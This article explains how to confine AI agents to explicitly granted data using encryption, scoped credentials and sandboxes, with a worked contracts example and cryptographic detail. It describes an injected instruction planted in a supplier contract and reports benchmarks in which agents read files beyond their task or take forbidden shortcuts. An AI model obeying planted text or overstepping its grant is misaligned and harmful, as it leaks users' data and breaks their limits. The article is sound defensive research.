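# Restricting AI agents to explicitly granted data: encryption, scoped credentials and sandboxes

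## What it means to grant an agent data

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools that let it read files, search a mailbox or query a database. To work for someone, an agent needs that person's data, and it usually gets far more than the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) observes that companies commonly give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might need. Those credentials stay valid whether or not the current task uses them.

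Restricting an agent to explicitly granted data means ensuring that it can obtain only what someone has given it permission to use, whatever text the model produces. There are three main ways to do this. The data can stay encrypted, with the agent holding keys to only part of it. The agent can carry a credential that a service accepts for only some requests. Or the agent can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it can reach few files and network addresses. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s.

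### How data reaches the model

A language model produces text and cannot open a file itself. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding program sends the model the task and a description of each available tool and its arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that might name the tool "read_file" and the path of a contract. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next output from the whole conversation, and the loop repeats until it gives an answer instead of another call. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines.

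The model therefore chooses what to access, and other software carries out the access with credentials that the model need never receive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that four parties may be involved: the user who wanted the task done, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. The service receives a valid credential with the request, but not what the user originally asked for.

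Once a result is in the context (the text the model works from), it can appear in any later output, including the answer, an email or the search terms the agent sends to an outside website. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company has already received the file's contents before the model produces any of this output. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat sending records to a hosted service as a disclosure that needs separate permission from reading them.

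### The contracts example

Maya's account can open all 4,000 files on her company's shared drive, including the payroll file. She asks an agent to summarise three supplier contracts today and to send the summary only to her. One supplier has planted a request in its contract for any AI system that reads it to hand over the payroll file.

Maya has given the agent a grant, which is explicit permission to use named data in named ways for a limited time. A complete grant specifies five things.

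- **Objects:** the three contracts.
- **Operations:** reading them, which leaves out editing, deleting and sharing.
- **Duration:** today.
- **Recipient:** Maya.
- **Use:** a summary, and not, for example, a price comparison for a rival supplier.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's boundary by data, tools, scope of the task and time. The recipient should be a separate element, because a person can be entitled to read a document but not to pass it on. Zhou and Zhang likewise argue that an agent's access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

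An agent's reach is distinct from its grant. Reach is all the data the agent could obtain with its keys, tokens and file access, whether or not it tries. Maya's task needs 3 files, so the excess is the agent's reach minus 3. If the agent logs in with Maya's account, its reach is 4,000 files and the excess is 3,997. If someone instead gives it a folder of 60 files that includes the contracts, the excess is 57. The count is a poor measure of harm, since the payroll file may matter more than the other 3,996 put together. Even with an excess of zero, the agent could violate the grant by reading only the three files it needs and mailing the summary to the wrong person.

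The same gap exists in human workplaces. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes technical permission (the platform will not stop an action) from delegation (someone assigned the work). Access control enforces permission, but only process, review and convention enforce delegation. If an engineer with production access restarts another team's service without being asked, they have caused an incident, even though nothing blocked the command.

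### Why an instruction is not a limit

Maya could write "only read these three files". This instruction goes into the model's context and makes it more likely to read only those files, but the agent can still access all 4,000.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents stay within limits that are stated but not technically enforced. They expanded 44 real cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks, then tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Their test environment left the forbidden actions possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the lowest rate for any combination of model, effort and program was 10.5%. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).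 In one run, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace, but the model searched the home directory outside it and read a private finance file.

The rate was lower in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, at 14.0% compared with 21.6%. This is a correlation, and the simulated user always answered promptly and correctly, which a busy person may not do.

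Cao and colleagues tested whether agents take more than they need when doing so is convenient. Each of their 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted but laborious route, and each also offers a tempting, forbidden shortcut. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded what was permitted in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by gathering unneeded data early on. The only model that did so in fewer than 10% of runs finished just 27% of its tasks, so it may have committed fewer violations only because it did less. The violations were mostly avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run finished the work without any.

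These figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues started from known failures and Cao and colleagues kept only tasks on which trial runs had sometimes gone wrong. In the second benchmark, professional norms also set part of the boundary, so a model sometimes had to infer what was off limits. A human audit of 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. But anyone relying on an instruction to limit an agent needs a failure rate near zero, and no model in either set of results came close to that while also getting the work done.

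Overreach can look innocent. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes an agent at a bank that had to check the status of Sarah Kim's commercial loan application. The agent ran a full-text search that also covered other applicants, and so it read that an unrelated man's immigration status was unclear. Its answer about the loan did not mention him, so someone who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers then asked whether any applicant had an unclear immigration status, the agent named him.

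### Prompt injection

The passage in the supplier's contract is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *NetInjectBench* (2026) uses the term indirect prompt injection only for cases like this one, where the instruction sits in outside content such as documents, web pages, support tickets or tool outputs. The attacker never talks to the agent. The attack works because the model receives Maya's request and the supplier's contract as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents are more exposed than chatbots because an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in a single task, and an attacker might control any of them.

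Surapani and colleagues regard the attack as a problem of authorization as much as of model behaviour. The supplier has no right to the payroll file, but Maya does, and the agent acts with her authority. The planted text therefore carries her authority for as long as the model follows it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

An injection succeeds only if the model chooses the forbidden request and something then executes it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested these two events separately. Five small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a planted instruction. After a model had read the planted text, the test system recorded its next request and replayed it under different credentials. One was a broad token, valid for the task but with no limit on actions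 or resources. The others permitted only the actions and resources that the task required.

The models chose an out-of-scope action 2,054 times in about 6,400 decisions. Under the broad token, harmful requests went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Under the narrow credentials, the check blocked every harmful request and allowed every permitted one. The requests were identical in both conditions, so the models were misled equally often in each. Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions and resources for each scenario by hand, so the experiment shows that a check works given a correct list, but not how a working company would produce one.

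Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure on the agent came from a malicious injection or from ordinary circumstances. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under injection and in 23.5% under ordinary pressure. On this evidence, a limit that responds only to signs of attack would miss most of the overstepping.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

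*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. The first, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason given is that a program that goes wrong, through error or malice, can misuse only the privileges it has. Under this principle, Maya's agent would have no access beyond what its task requires.

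Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Checking one route to a file does little if the agent can reach the file by an unchecked route. Suppose the "read_file" tool refuses every path except the three contracts, but the agent also has a tool that runs shell commands. The model can then bypass the check in "read_file" and print the payroll file with a one-line command.

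The component that does the checking is called the reference monitor. Anderson (1972) proposed the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that some of them would be malicious and able to run their own programs. He therefore required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely. He judged a commercial operating system of the day by these requirements. Most of its supervisor program ran with memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to verify.

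A language model fails the same standard if it controls its own access. Text in a contract can change what it does, which amounts to tampering, and no one can test it on every text it might read. The monitor has to be ordinary software, such as the drive's permission check or the operating system's kernel.

Kanchi and Noyan disagree about how finely least privilege can be applied. Kanchi argues that least privilege for each task is impractical at scale, because companies grant permissions by role while assignments change by the hour, and no organisation reissues its access policies for every ticket. Noyan argues that it is practical for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text, which a program can read and turn into a list of permissions before the work begins.

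### Access lists and capabilities

A reference monitor needs a record of who may do what. The usual picture is a table with a cell for each pairing of a requester and an object. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, draw one with a row for each resource and a column for each party. For the contracts example, with a colleague of Maya's added, it might look like this:

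| Object | Maya | Maya's agent, today | Luis, in purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three contracts | read, write | read | read, write |
| The payroll file | read | none | none |
| The other 3,996 files | read, write | none | read |

Each row is an access list. The drive stores this list with the object and checks it on every request, so it must first establish who is asking. Each column is a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that both names an object and gives the right to use it, and the holder presents it with the request. Capabilities date from the 1960s, when designers proposed giving every running computation a list of such references, each with the operations it permitted. Signed tokens are one modern form of capability.

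Both readings contain the same permissions, but each makes a different question easy to answer. The payroll file's row shows who can open it. The agent's column shows what the agent can reach, and finding that out from access lists would require searching the lists of all 4,000 files. A cell should hold "None" until someone decides otherwise, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. A file that Luis adds to the drive this afternoon is then automatically closed to the agent.

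The middle column exists only if the drive can distinguish the agent from Maya. If the agent logs in with Maya's account, the drive finds her name on the access list and applies her permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer capabilities for agents partly because agents may be numerous and short-lived, and the holder of a capability can pass on a narrower one without anyone editing a list at every service. Noyan cautions that classical capability systems relied on programs to look after their own capabilities and narrow them before passing them on, and that nobody should trust a language model to do this. Some other component has to hold the credentials and decide their scope.

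The table covers objects and operations, and an expiry time can limit duration. The table does not control who later receives the data or how it is used, because both happen after a permitted read. Saltzer and Schroeder described controlling these as "putting strings on information". Their example was a person who gives income figures to a tax adviser but does not want them to reach a company that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems with such controls were rare and incomplete in 1975. One of them, ADEPT, labelled every output file with the highest classification of anything the program had read while producing it.

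### What agents change

The older designs mostly assumed that a programmer had already written down what a program would do, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang list first, among the difficulties of controlling agents, that the plan is incomplete when the task is delegated. The agent may discover that it needs a resource only after it has seen an intermediate result. For example, Maya believes her task needs three files, but if the second contract refers to a price schedule in a separate document, a good summary needs four.

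Their second difficulty is that what an agent reads can properly influence its decisions without carrying any authority. The useful reference to the price schedule and the malicious request for the payroll file both reach the model as words in a contract that point to another file. A monitor that sees only file requests cannot tell them apart by their origin, and the attacker is trying to manipulate the model's own judgement of the difference. If the grant explicitly covers only three files, the monitor refuses both requests, and the agent has to interrupt Maya, who can add the schedule. Widening the grant in advance, for instance to the whole contracts folder, avoids the interruption but again gives the agent access to more than it needs.

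A third difficulty is that work can outlast the permission behind it. A second agent that took over part of the task may carry on after Maya has changed her mind, and an agent that loses access to a contract may still have a stored copy.

### Where a limit can sit

If the planted passage succeeds, the model outputs a call to read the payroll file. That call has to leave the agent's process, reach the drive and return readable contents, and a limit can block it at any of those steps. If the payroll file is encrypted and the agent has no key, the call returns only scrambled bytes. If the agent's credential doesn't cover the file, the drive checks the request against the credential and refuses it. If the agent runs in a sandbox that contains copies of the three contracts and has no route to the drive, the program has no payroll file to open. The sandbox can also restrict outgoing traffic, which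 can affect who receives the summary.

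## Encryption as the limit: the agent reads only what it has keys for

Cryptographic enforcement stores data only as ciphertext, the scrambled form that encryption produces, and gives keys only to those allowed to read it. The limit takes effect at decryption, so without the key, Maya's agent can't read the encrypted payroll file, no matter how it got the file or why it asked for it.

### Encryption that does not confine an agent

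Most cloud services encrypt what they store, but the service usually keeps the keys and decrypts a file for any caller whose request it accepts. This arrangement, called encryption at rest, protects the company against a thief who takes a disk from the data centre. An agent logged in as Maya can still get all 4,000 files as plaintext (readable data) by requesting them, because only the service's access check limits what the agent can read.

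Signed tokens also use cryptography, but they leave the data readable. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design for authorizing agents' tool calls. A policy engine checks each request and issues a short-lived signed token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call. The signature stops the agent from forging a token, but if the gateway skipped its check, the agent would receive readable data.

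In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the agent a cryptographic key that works for between five minutes and two hours, depending on how much the user trusts the agent. The agent proves that it has the key by combining it with a random number that the website displays. The website then looks up which data the user allows that agent to see. The key identifies the agent, and the website's own software enforces the limit.

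Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, note that every credential system of this kind needs a trusted reference monitor to check the credentials. They design encrypted storage that needs no monitor for reads. Any user can download any file, but can read only the files for which an administrator has issued them keys. The encryption also keeps the cloud provider from reading the files, which was its original purpose. Writes still need a small monitor because encryption cannot stop someone from overwriting a file, so the provider checks a digital signature before accepting a new version.

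### Wrapping a key for each reader

The standard way to share an encrypted file uses two kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Symmetric encryption is orders of magnitude faster, so it encrypts the file, and public-key encryption encrypts only the file's short symmetric key. Encrypting one key with another is called wrapping.

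In the contracts example, suppose each of the 4,000 files is encrypted with its own random symmetric key. The drive stores each encrypted file alongside a wrapped copy of its key for every person allowed to read the file. Maya grants her agent access to the three contracts as follows.

1. Her software creates a new key pair for the agent and gives the private key to the program that runs the agent.
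2. The software uses Maya's own private key to unwrap the file keys of the three contracts.
3. It wraps those three file keys again with the agent's public key and uploads the results.
4. When the model calls for a contract, the program downloads the encrypted file and the agent's wrapped key, unwraps the key, decrypts the file and adds the text to the model's context.
5. If the model calls for the payroll file, the program can download it but finds no key wrapped for the agent. The agent's private key cannot open the copy wrapped for Maya.

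The drive still stores only one encrypted version of each file, along with a separate wrapped key for each reader allowed to open it. Maya has 4,000 wrapped keys, and Luis, the colleague in purchasing who can read everything except payroll, has 3,999. The agent has 3, so it can read only those three files. The drive holds 8,002 wrapped keys in all.

That precision requires a separate key for each file. If the company had encrypted a folder of 60 files with one key, Maya could not share the three contracts without also sharing the other 57 files. For convenience, Garrison and colleagues add a layer in which a user's key opens a role's key, and the role's key opens the keys of all the files that the role may read. An agent that received the purchasing role's key could read everything Luis can, and the encryption would not limit it to the files its task required.

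Wrapped keys also cover only part of what Maya meant. They can grant read access without write access but not the reverse, since anyone editing an encrypted file must first be able to decrypt it. They do not expire on their own, and withdrawing one after the agent has used it takes a lot of work. Once the agent has decrypted a contract, the keys cannot control who receives the summary.

### Encrypting to a name or a policy

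In ordinary public-key encryption, the sender must first get the recipient's public key. Identity-based encryption removes that step by letting any string, such as an email address or a role name, serve as the public key. It consists of four algorithms.

- **Setup** produces public parameters, which everyone may know, and a master secret key, which a trusted authority keeps.
- **Extract** takes the master secret key and an identity, and produces the private key for that identity.
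- **Encrypt** takes the public parameters, an identity and a message, and produces a ciphertext.
- **Decrypt** takes a private key and a ciphertext, and returns the message if the key matches the identity.

In the Boneh–Franklin scheme, a well-known version, the authority picks a secret number *s* and publishes two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *sP*. No publicly known method can feasibly recover *s* from these two points. A hash function turns the identity into a third point, *Q*, and Extract returns *sQ* as the private key.

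The scheme also uses a pairing, a function *e* of two points for which *e*(*aX*, *bY*) = *e*(*X*, *Y*)<sup>*ab*</sup>. The sender needs only the name and the public points to encrypt. The sender picks a random number *r*, hides the message with a mask computed from *e*(*Q*, *sP*)<sup>*r*</sup>, and sends *rP* with the masked message. The recipient computes *e*(*sQ*, *rP*). Both expressions equal *e*(*Q*, *P*)<sup>*rs*</sup>, so the recipient can remove the mask.

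For Maya, the identity could be a string such as "Maya's agent, supplier contracts, 5 December". Her software could wrap the three file keys to that string before the agent exists, and the agent would collect its private key when it starts. However, the authority can generate the private key for any identity and so read everything. Garrison and colleagues do not consider this a weakness in a company, where administrators can already give themselves any permission, and they suggest splitting the master key among several people if it is a concern. Agents add another risk, because an agent using Maya's login can ask for her key as well as its own if the authority issues keys to anyone logged in as her.

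Attribute-based encryption lets a sender encrypt data under a policy instead of to a single name. Each private key carries a set of attributes and can decrypt the data only if those attributes satisfy the policy. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025), a survey, describes such a scheme for language models, with the example of a medical query that only a model with the attributes "role = doctor AND clearance = high" can decrypt. In a sound scheme, agents cannot pool their keys, so a doctor's agent with low clearance and a clerk's agent with high clearance could not decrypt the query together.

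The flexibility has two drawbacks. Longer policies require more pairings, which are the slowest step. An attribute can also open files that nobody had in mind when issuing the key. If Maya's agent receives a key with the attribute "department = purchasing", it can read every file that anyone later encrypts for that department. With individually wrapped keys, the agent can't read a new file until someone wraps that file's key for it.

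### The argument and its premises

The case for encryption as a limit on agents has three premises.

1. The data exists only as ciphertext wherever the agent can reach it.
2. The agent does not have the key, and cannot get another program to use the key on its behalf.
3. The encryption scheme is sound, meaning that nobody can feasibly recover the plaintext without the key.

It follows that the agent cannot read the data, whatever anyone tells it. None of the premises depends on the model's behaviour, so the conclusion holds even if an injection is more persuasive or the model is less careful. An instruction to read only three files, by contrast, works only if the model follows it. But the conclusion relies on every premise being true, and each of them can be false.

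The first one most commonly fails because of plaintext copies. The payroll clerk may have emailed the spreadsheet to Maya. Maya's laptop may keep decrypted copies of recent files, and a search index may contain the text of documents that are encrypted everywhere else. An agent that can search her mail or disk then needs no key. Encryption also protects only the file, not the facts in it. If someone copies salary totals into a budget that twenty people may read, all twenty can read the totals with the budget's key. The scheme also does not protect files that nobody enrolled in it.

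The second premise fails if the agent runs on Maya's laptop under her account and her private key is a file there. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' test that searched the home directory and read a finance file could have found a key the same way. Keeping the key in a hardware chip stops the agent from copying it, but may not stop the agent from using it. If Maya's file-sharing program decrypts whatever her session requests, the agent can ask that program for the payroll file. Keeping the agent away from both the key and any software that will use the key for it requires a separate account, machine or sandbox, because encryption alone cannot separate them.

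For years the third premise was the safest of the three, but it has recently become less certain. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now assumes that well-resourced states could break at least one widely deployed public-key system.

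Several cryptographers are suspicious of P-256, a common elliptic curve. But in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi said he saw no sign that browser makers believe it can be broken in practice today.

For files like Maya's, the wrapping is the exposed part, because someone who breaks its public-key encryption recovers the file keys without having to attack the encryption of the files. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST plans to disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035 but expects strong symmetric encryption to remain adequate. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency has since promised an earlier timetable, without giving dates.

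A large quantum computer would break Boneh–Franklin encryption because it relies on elliptic curves, and unlike ordinary key wrapping, it has no standard quantum-resistant replacement. The contracts agent is unlikely to mount such an attack during its task, but someone could copy the ciphertext now and decrypt it years later. This is a good reason to keep an ordinary access check in front of encrypted files.

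### AgentCrypt

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research, 2025, revised 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to apply these methods to agents. It addresses the risk that an agent with private data and a way to send messages can leak that data by mistake, without an attacker. In healthcare or finance a single leak can break the law, so *AgentCrypt* aims for a guarantee that holds even for the worst output the model could produce. It therefore leaves encryption to a conventional program around the model, called the wrapper, and the model cannot switch encryption off.

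In the typical setting, one agent acts for a user and another, the database agent, looks things up. The framework offers three levels of protection.

| Level | What the database agent does | What it sees | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends data as it is | Plaintext | Anyone who receives it |
| 2 | Retrieves items | Ciphertext | Holders of the key for each item's policy |
| 3 | Computes on items | Plaintext, as a rule | Those allowed to read every item involved |

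Level 1 gives no protection and suits only public information, such as product details. At Level 2, every database cell has a tag with its access policy, and the policy's name serves as the identity in Boneh–Franklin encryption. The database agent decides which cells answer the user's question and calls a tool to fetch them. The tool encrypts each value under its policy before returning it, so the agent passes on ciphertext that it cannot read.

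The paper illustrates this with a mix-up of names. A human resources agent asks an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses Aron with Aaron. The assistant fetches Aaron's salary, and the tool encrypts it for Aaron's manager. Alice cannot decrypt what she receives, so the task fails, but nobody learns Aaron's salary. If Alice managed both men, she would be able to read the wrong salary.

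Encryption is especially useful when data passes through several agents. In another example, a loan agent requests an applicant's credit score from a database agent through three intermediaries. An access token could limit who may request the score, but each intermediary relaying the answer would normally read it. With encryption, the intermediaries relay ciphertext that only the loan agent can decrypt.

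At Level 2, the tool encrypts data as it leaves the database, so the values may be stored there unencrypted, and an agent with another route in could bypass the encryption. The user's agent decrypts results with the user's own secret key, and in one of the paper's extended designs, the user gives the agent that key along with the question. Maya's key opens all 4,000 files, so an agent with her key could read the payroll file. AgentCrypt as described would limit the agent to what Maya may see. Limiting it to three contracts requires giving the agent its own identity and keys.

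### The intersection rule

Many useful tasks need more than retrieval. To compute an average or summarise three contracts, an agent normally has to read the data first. Level 3 permits this and controls who can read the result. By default, only someone who may read every input may read the output. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read item *x*, then an output *y* made from items *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> has

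*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ *R*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The rule is this strict because an answer can reveal data it does not contain. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks the agent to return her salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. If the wrapper based access only on the salary returned, Alice could decrypt the answer, and seeing whose salary it was would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Under the intersection rule, she cannot decrypt the answer, because it depends on all three salaries and she may not read Charlie's.

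To implement the rule, the wrapper joins the policy names into one identity and encrypts to it. The key authority issues the matching private key only to someone with permission under every policy in the name. The formal security model adds a check on the recipient before the wrapper releases any output, because even an unreadable message could convey information through its timing or length.

The wrapper cannot detect which inputs influenced the model's answer, so it treats everything in the context as an influence. If the agent fetches one unnecessary record, the person who asked may be unable to read a harmless result. The rule would also block ordinary statistics, since few employees are allowed to see every salary behind a company average. Karthikeyan and colleagues deal with this by allowing approved tools that compute one fixed function, such as an average, and attach a policy that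 lets more people read the result. Someone has to decide in advance whether the average is safe to release, because in a department of two, either person could work out the other's salary from it.

In Maya's case, the rule helps against the supplier. Maya and Luis may both read the three contracts, but only Maya may read the payroll file. If the agent follows the planted request and reads the payroll file too, the wrapper encrypts everything the agent then produces so that only Maya can open it, and a copy sent to the supplier would be useless. But if the agent reads only the contracts, as it should, Luis can also open the summary, although Maya asked for it to go only to her. This is because the rule works out recipients from the permissions on the inputs, which were broader than her grant. To exclude Luis, the wrapper would need her name as an additional condition.

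### What the 100% covers

The guarantee's formal definition compares a real situation with an ideal one. In the real one, an attacker dictates every output of the model, and the wrapper around the model works as designed. In the ideal one, the attacker interacts with a simulator that can obtain only the database entries the attacker is allowed to see. If the attacker cannot tell the two apart, controlling the model reveals nothing beyond those entries. Karthikeyan and colleagues state that all their levels meet this definition. The definition assumes an honest wrapper that the agent cannot bypass, so all of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor apply to the wrapper.

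They also tested the system on synthetic databases, with scenarios modelled on American and European privacy laws. A language model generated the scenarios and people checked them. They report that agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of the 914 scenarios and that the system preserved privacy in 100%.

The first figure, 84.14%, is an average over very different categories. The total of 914 scenarios appears to count the same 144 everyday scenarios four times, once for each kind of error, such as choosing the wrong database or the wrong tool. The agents avoided each kind of error in 94.5% to 98.6% of cases. The remaining 338 scenarios cover attacks and harder failures, and there the average works out at about 63%. In these, the agents handled impersonation well (98.6%), but they sent data to the right recipient through a chain of agents only 48.2% of the time and failed all 12 scenarios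 based on real data thefts.

Privacy also held in those 12, which is the strongest illustration of the design. They are based on two incidents. In one, an attacker posted instructions in a public code repository, and an agent that read them copied details of the user's private repositories into a public proposal. According to the paper, the proposal would contain only ciphertext with AgentCrypt. In the other, an email led an assistant to load an image from the attacker's server, with private text added to the web address. Part of the defence there is the wrapper's block on unauthorised outgoing requests, a network restriction that would work without encryption.

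The 100% result is best read as a check that the software worked as designed. If the wrapper always encrypts and the encryption is sound, no recipient without the right key can read the data, however badly the agents reason. Testing more scenarios of the same kind would add little information. The risk lies in data the design does not cover, especially data with a missing or incorrect tag.

Missing tags are easier to handle than incorrect ones. The researchers removed tags from cells in 10 databases and ran 120 queries aimed at those cells. Each time, the tool stopped with an error before returning anything. The tool can't detect an incorrect tag. If someone tags the payroll file as open to all employees, the wrapper will encrypt it so that all employees can read it, and every test of the encryption will pass. Karthikeyan and colleagues call this a data governance problem and leave it to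 checks made before the agents start work.

Those checks may put a language model back in the trusted part of the system. A company with millions of untagged records is unlikely to label them by hand, and the paper suggests developing model-based methods to do it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a similar gate between an assistant and a store of labelled documents. It notes that the assistant can be untrusted, but a model that writes the labels must be trusted, because a corrupted label makes the gate enforce the wrong policy. Records of who holds which role must be trusted too. If the company's directory wrongly lists Luis as payroll manager, he gets access to the payroll data.

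Some information remains unencrypted even when all the data is tagged correctly. AgentCrypt leaves column names and record identifiers readable so that agents can find what they need. In a database of disciplinary cases, an employee's identifier may be the most sensitive entry. A permitted answer can also let someone infer information that it doesn't state.

A more basic limit of Level 3 is that the agent normally works on plaintext, so the encryption restricts who can read its answers but doesn't stop the agent from reading the inputs. A company that hosts the model also receives the salaries unencrypted. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing directly on ciphertext, would avoid this. AgentCrypt offers it as an option for the most sensitive data, but it is far slower.

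## What encryption makes hard: revocation, search and computation

The agent's keys will still work after Maya's grant ends. A service can refuse an expired access token because it checks the token at every request, but nothing checks permission when a program decrypts a file it has already downloaded. Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, therefore means changing the keys and eventually re-encrypting the data.

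### Why revocation needs new keys

Deleting the agent's three wrapped keys from the drive would not be enough, because the agent's program had to unwrap a file's key to read each contract and may have kept a copy. Garrison and colleagues argue that no reasonable threat model can assume it didn't, since even a limited adversary could store every file key it could once unwrap. At 32 bytes each, the keys to all 4,000 files would take up only 128 kilobytes.

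Maya's software therefore has to choose a new key for each contract, re-encrypt the contract with it, and wrap the key for everyone who keeps access. For three contracts and two remaining readers, Maya and Luis, that means three file encryptions and six wrapped keys. This protects later versions of the contracts, and the current versions if the agent kept a key but no copy of the text. It can't take back anything the agent has already read.

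The re-encryption can happen immediately or lazily. Doing it immediately means locking each file, downloading it, decrypting it, encrypting it under the new key and uploading it. With lazy re-encryption, the administrator issues the new key immediately, but the stored file stays under the old key until someone edits and saves it. Garrison and colleagues choose the lazy method because it saves so much work, but note that it does not suit every situation. It is a poor fit for signed contracts, which might never be edited again. The old ciphertext could then stay on the drive for years, and any agent that kept the old key could read it.

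### Removing one agent from a role

Removing an agent's access takes more work when that access comes through a role. Suppose the agent were one of 40 members of a role that gives access to all 4,000 files. In Garrison and colleagues' system, an administrator would remove the agent from the role as follows.

1. Create a new role key and encrypt it for the 39 remaining members and the administrator (40 encryptions).
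2. Unwrap the 4,000 current file keys and wrap them again under the new role key, so that the remaining members can still read the files (4,000 encryptions).
3. Create 4,000 new file keys for future edits and wrap each one under the new role key (4,000 encryptions).

Removing one agent thus takes 8,040 public-key encryptions. The general formula is

*N* = *m* + Σ<sub>*f*</sub> (*v*<sub>*f*</sub> + *r*<sub>*f*</sub>),

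where *m* is the number of members, *v*<sub>*f*</sub> is the number of key versions in use for file *f*, and *r*<sub>*f*</sub> is the number of roles that can open it. The example assumes one version and one role per file. If the administrator removes a second agent before anyone has edited the files, each file already has two key versions and the count rises to about 12,000.

Garrison and colleagues estimated this overhead for real organisations. They built one version of their system on identity-based encryption and another on ordinary public-key encryption, and proved both correct. They simulated a month of administration 100 times for each of six real sets of roles and permissions, which ranged from 35 to 493 users. Revocations made up 0% to 30% of the changes.

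Withdrawing one permission from a role took a few encryptions, but removing one user from a role took hundreds or thousands on average. The two versions required about the same amount of work. Immediate re-encryption added less than 1% to the number of file encryptions at a university, but 63% in a dataset from a set of company firewalls.

Garrison and colleagues conclude that the overhead is "likely prohibitive" wherever permissions change even a little. Computing time alone does not support that conclusion, since a typical removal took between 2 and 20 seconds on a workstation of the time, and at the same rates the 8,040 encryptions and their signatures would take about a minute. They point out, however, that their figures leave out communication, storage and the handling of simultaneous edits.

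Agents make the problem worse because they are added and removed often. The simulated organisations made roughly one or two administrative changes a day. If a company ran 500 agent tasks a day, and added a new agent to the role for each task and removed it afterwards, it would need about 4 million encryptions and eight hours of that workstation's time every day.

### Cheaper ways to revoke

Proxy re-encryption lets the storage provider convert a wrapped file key from an old role key to a new one without seeing the file key. This spares the administrator from wrapping keys again, but the files themselves do not change, so an agent that kept a file's key can still open that file. Revocation tends to take more work with attribute-based encryption, where revoking one key can mean re-encrypting every file it could open and then reissuing keys to other users who share the affected attributes.

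A company can also put its own server in front of the encrypted storage. The server holds the keys, checks each request and returns plaintext to authorised readers. The agent never receives a key, so revoking its access takes one change to the server's access list. But, as with encryption at rest, only the server's access check limits what the agent can read.

Most of this work is avoidable when a task is short. Maya's software could copy the three contracts, encrypt the copies under keys made only for this task, and give the agent only those keys. When the task ends, the software deletes the copies. The agent never had the keys to the originals, so those keys don't need to be replaced, and Luis's access is unaffected. The software only has to encrypt three files and wrap three keys.

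This works when someone can name the files in advance and the agent only reads them. It works less well for an agent that runs for months, needs the latest version of each file, or must look through all 4,000 to find the right ones.

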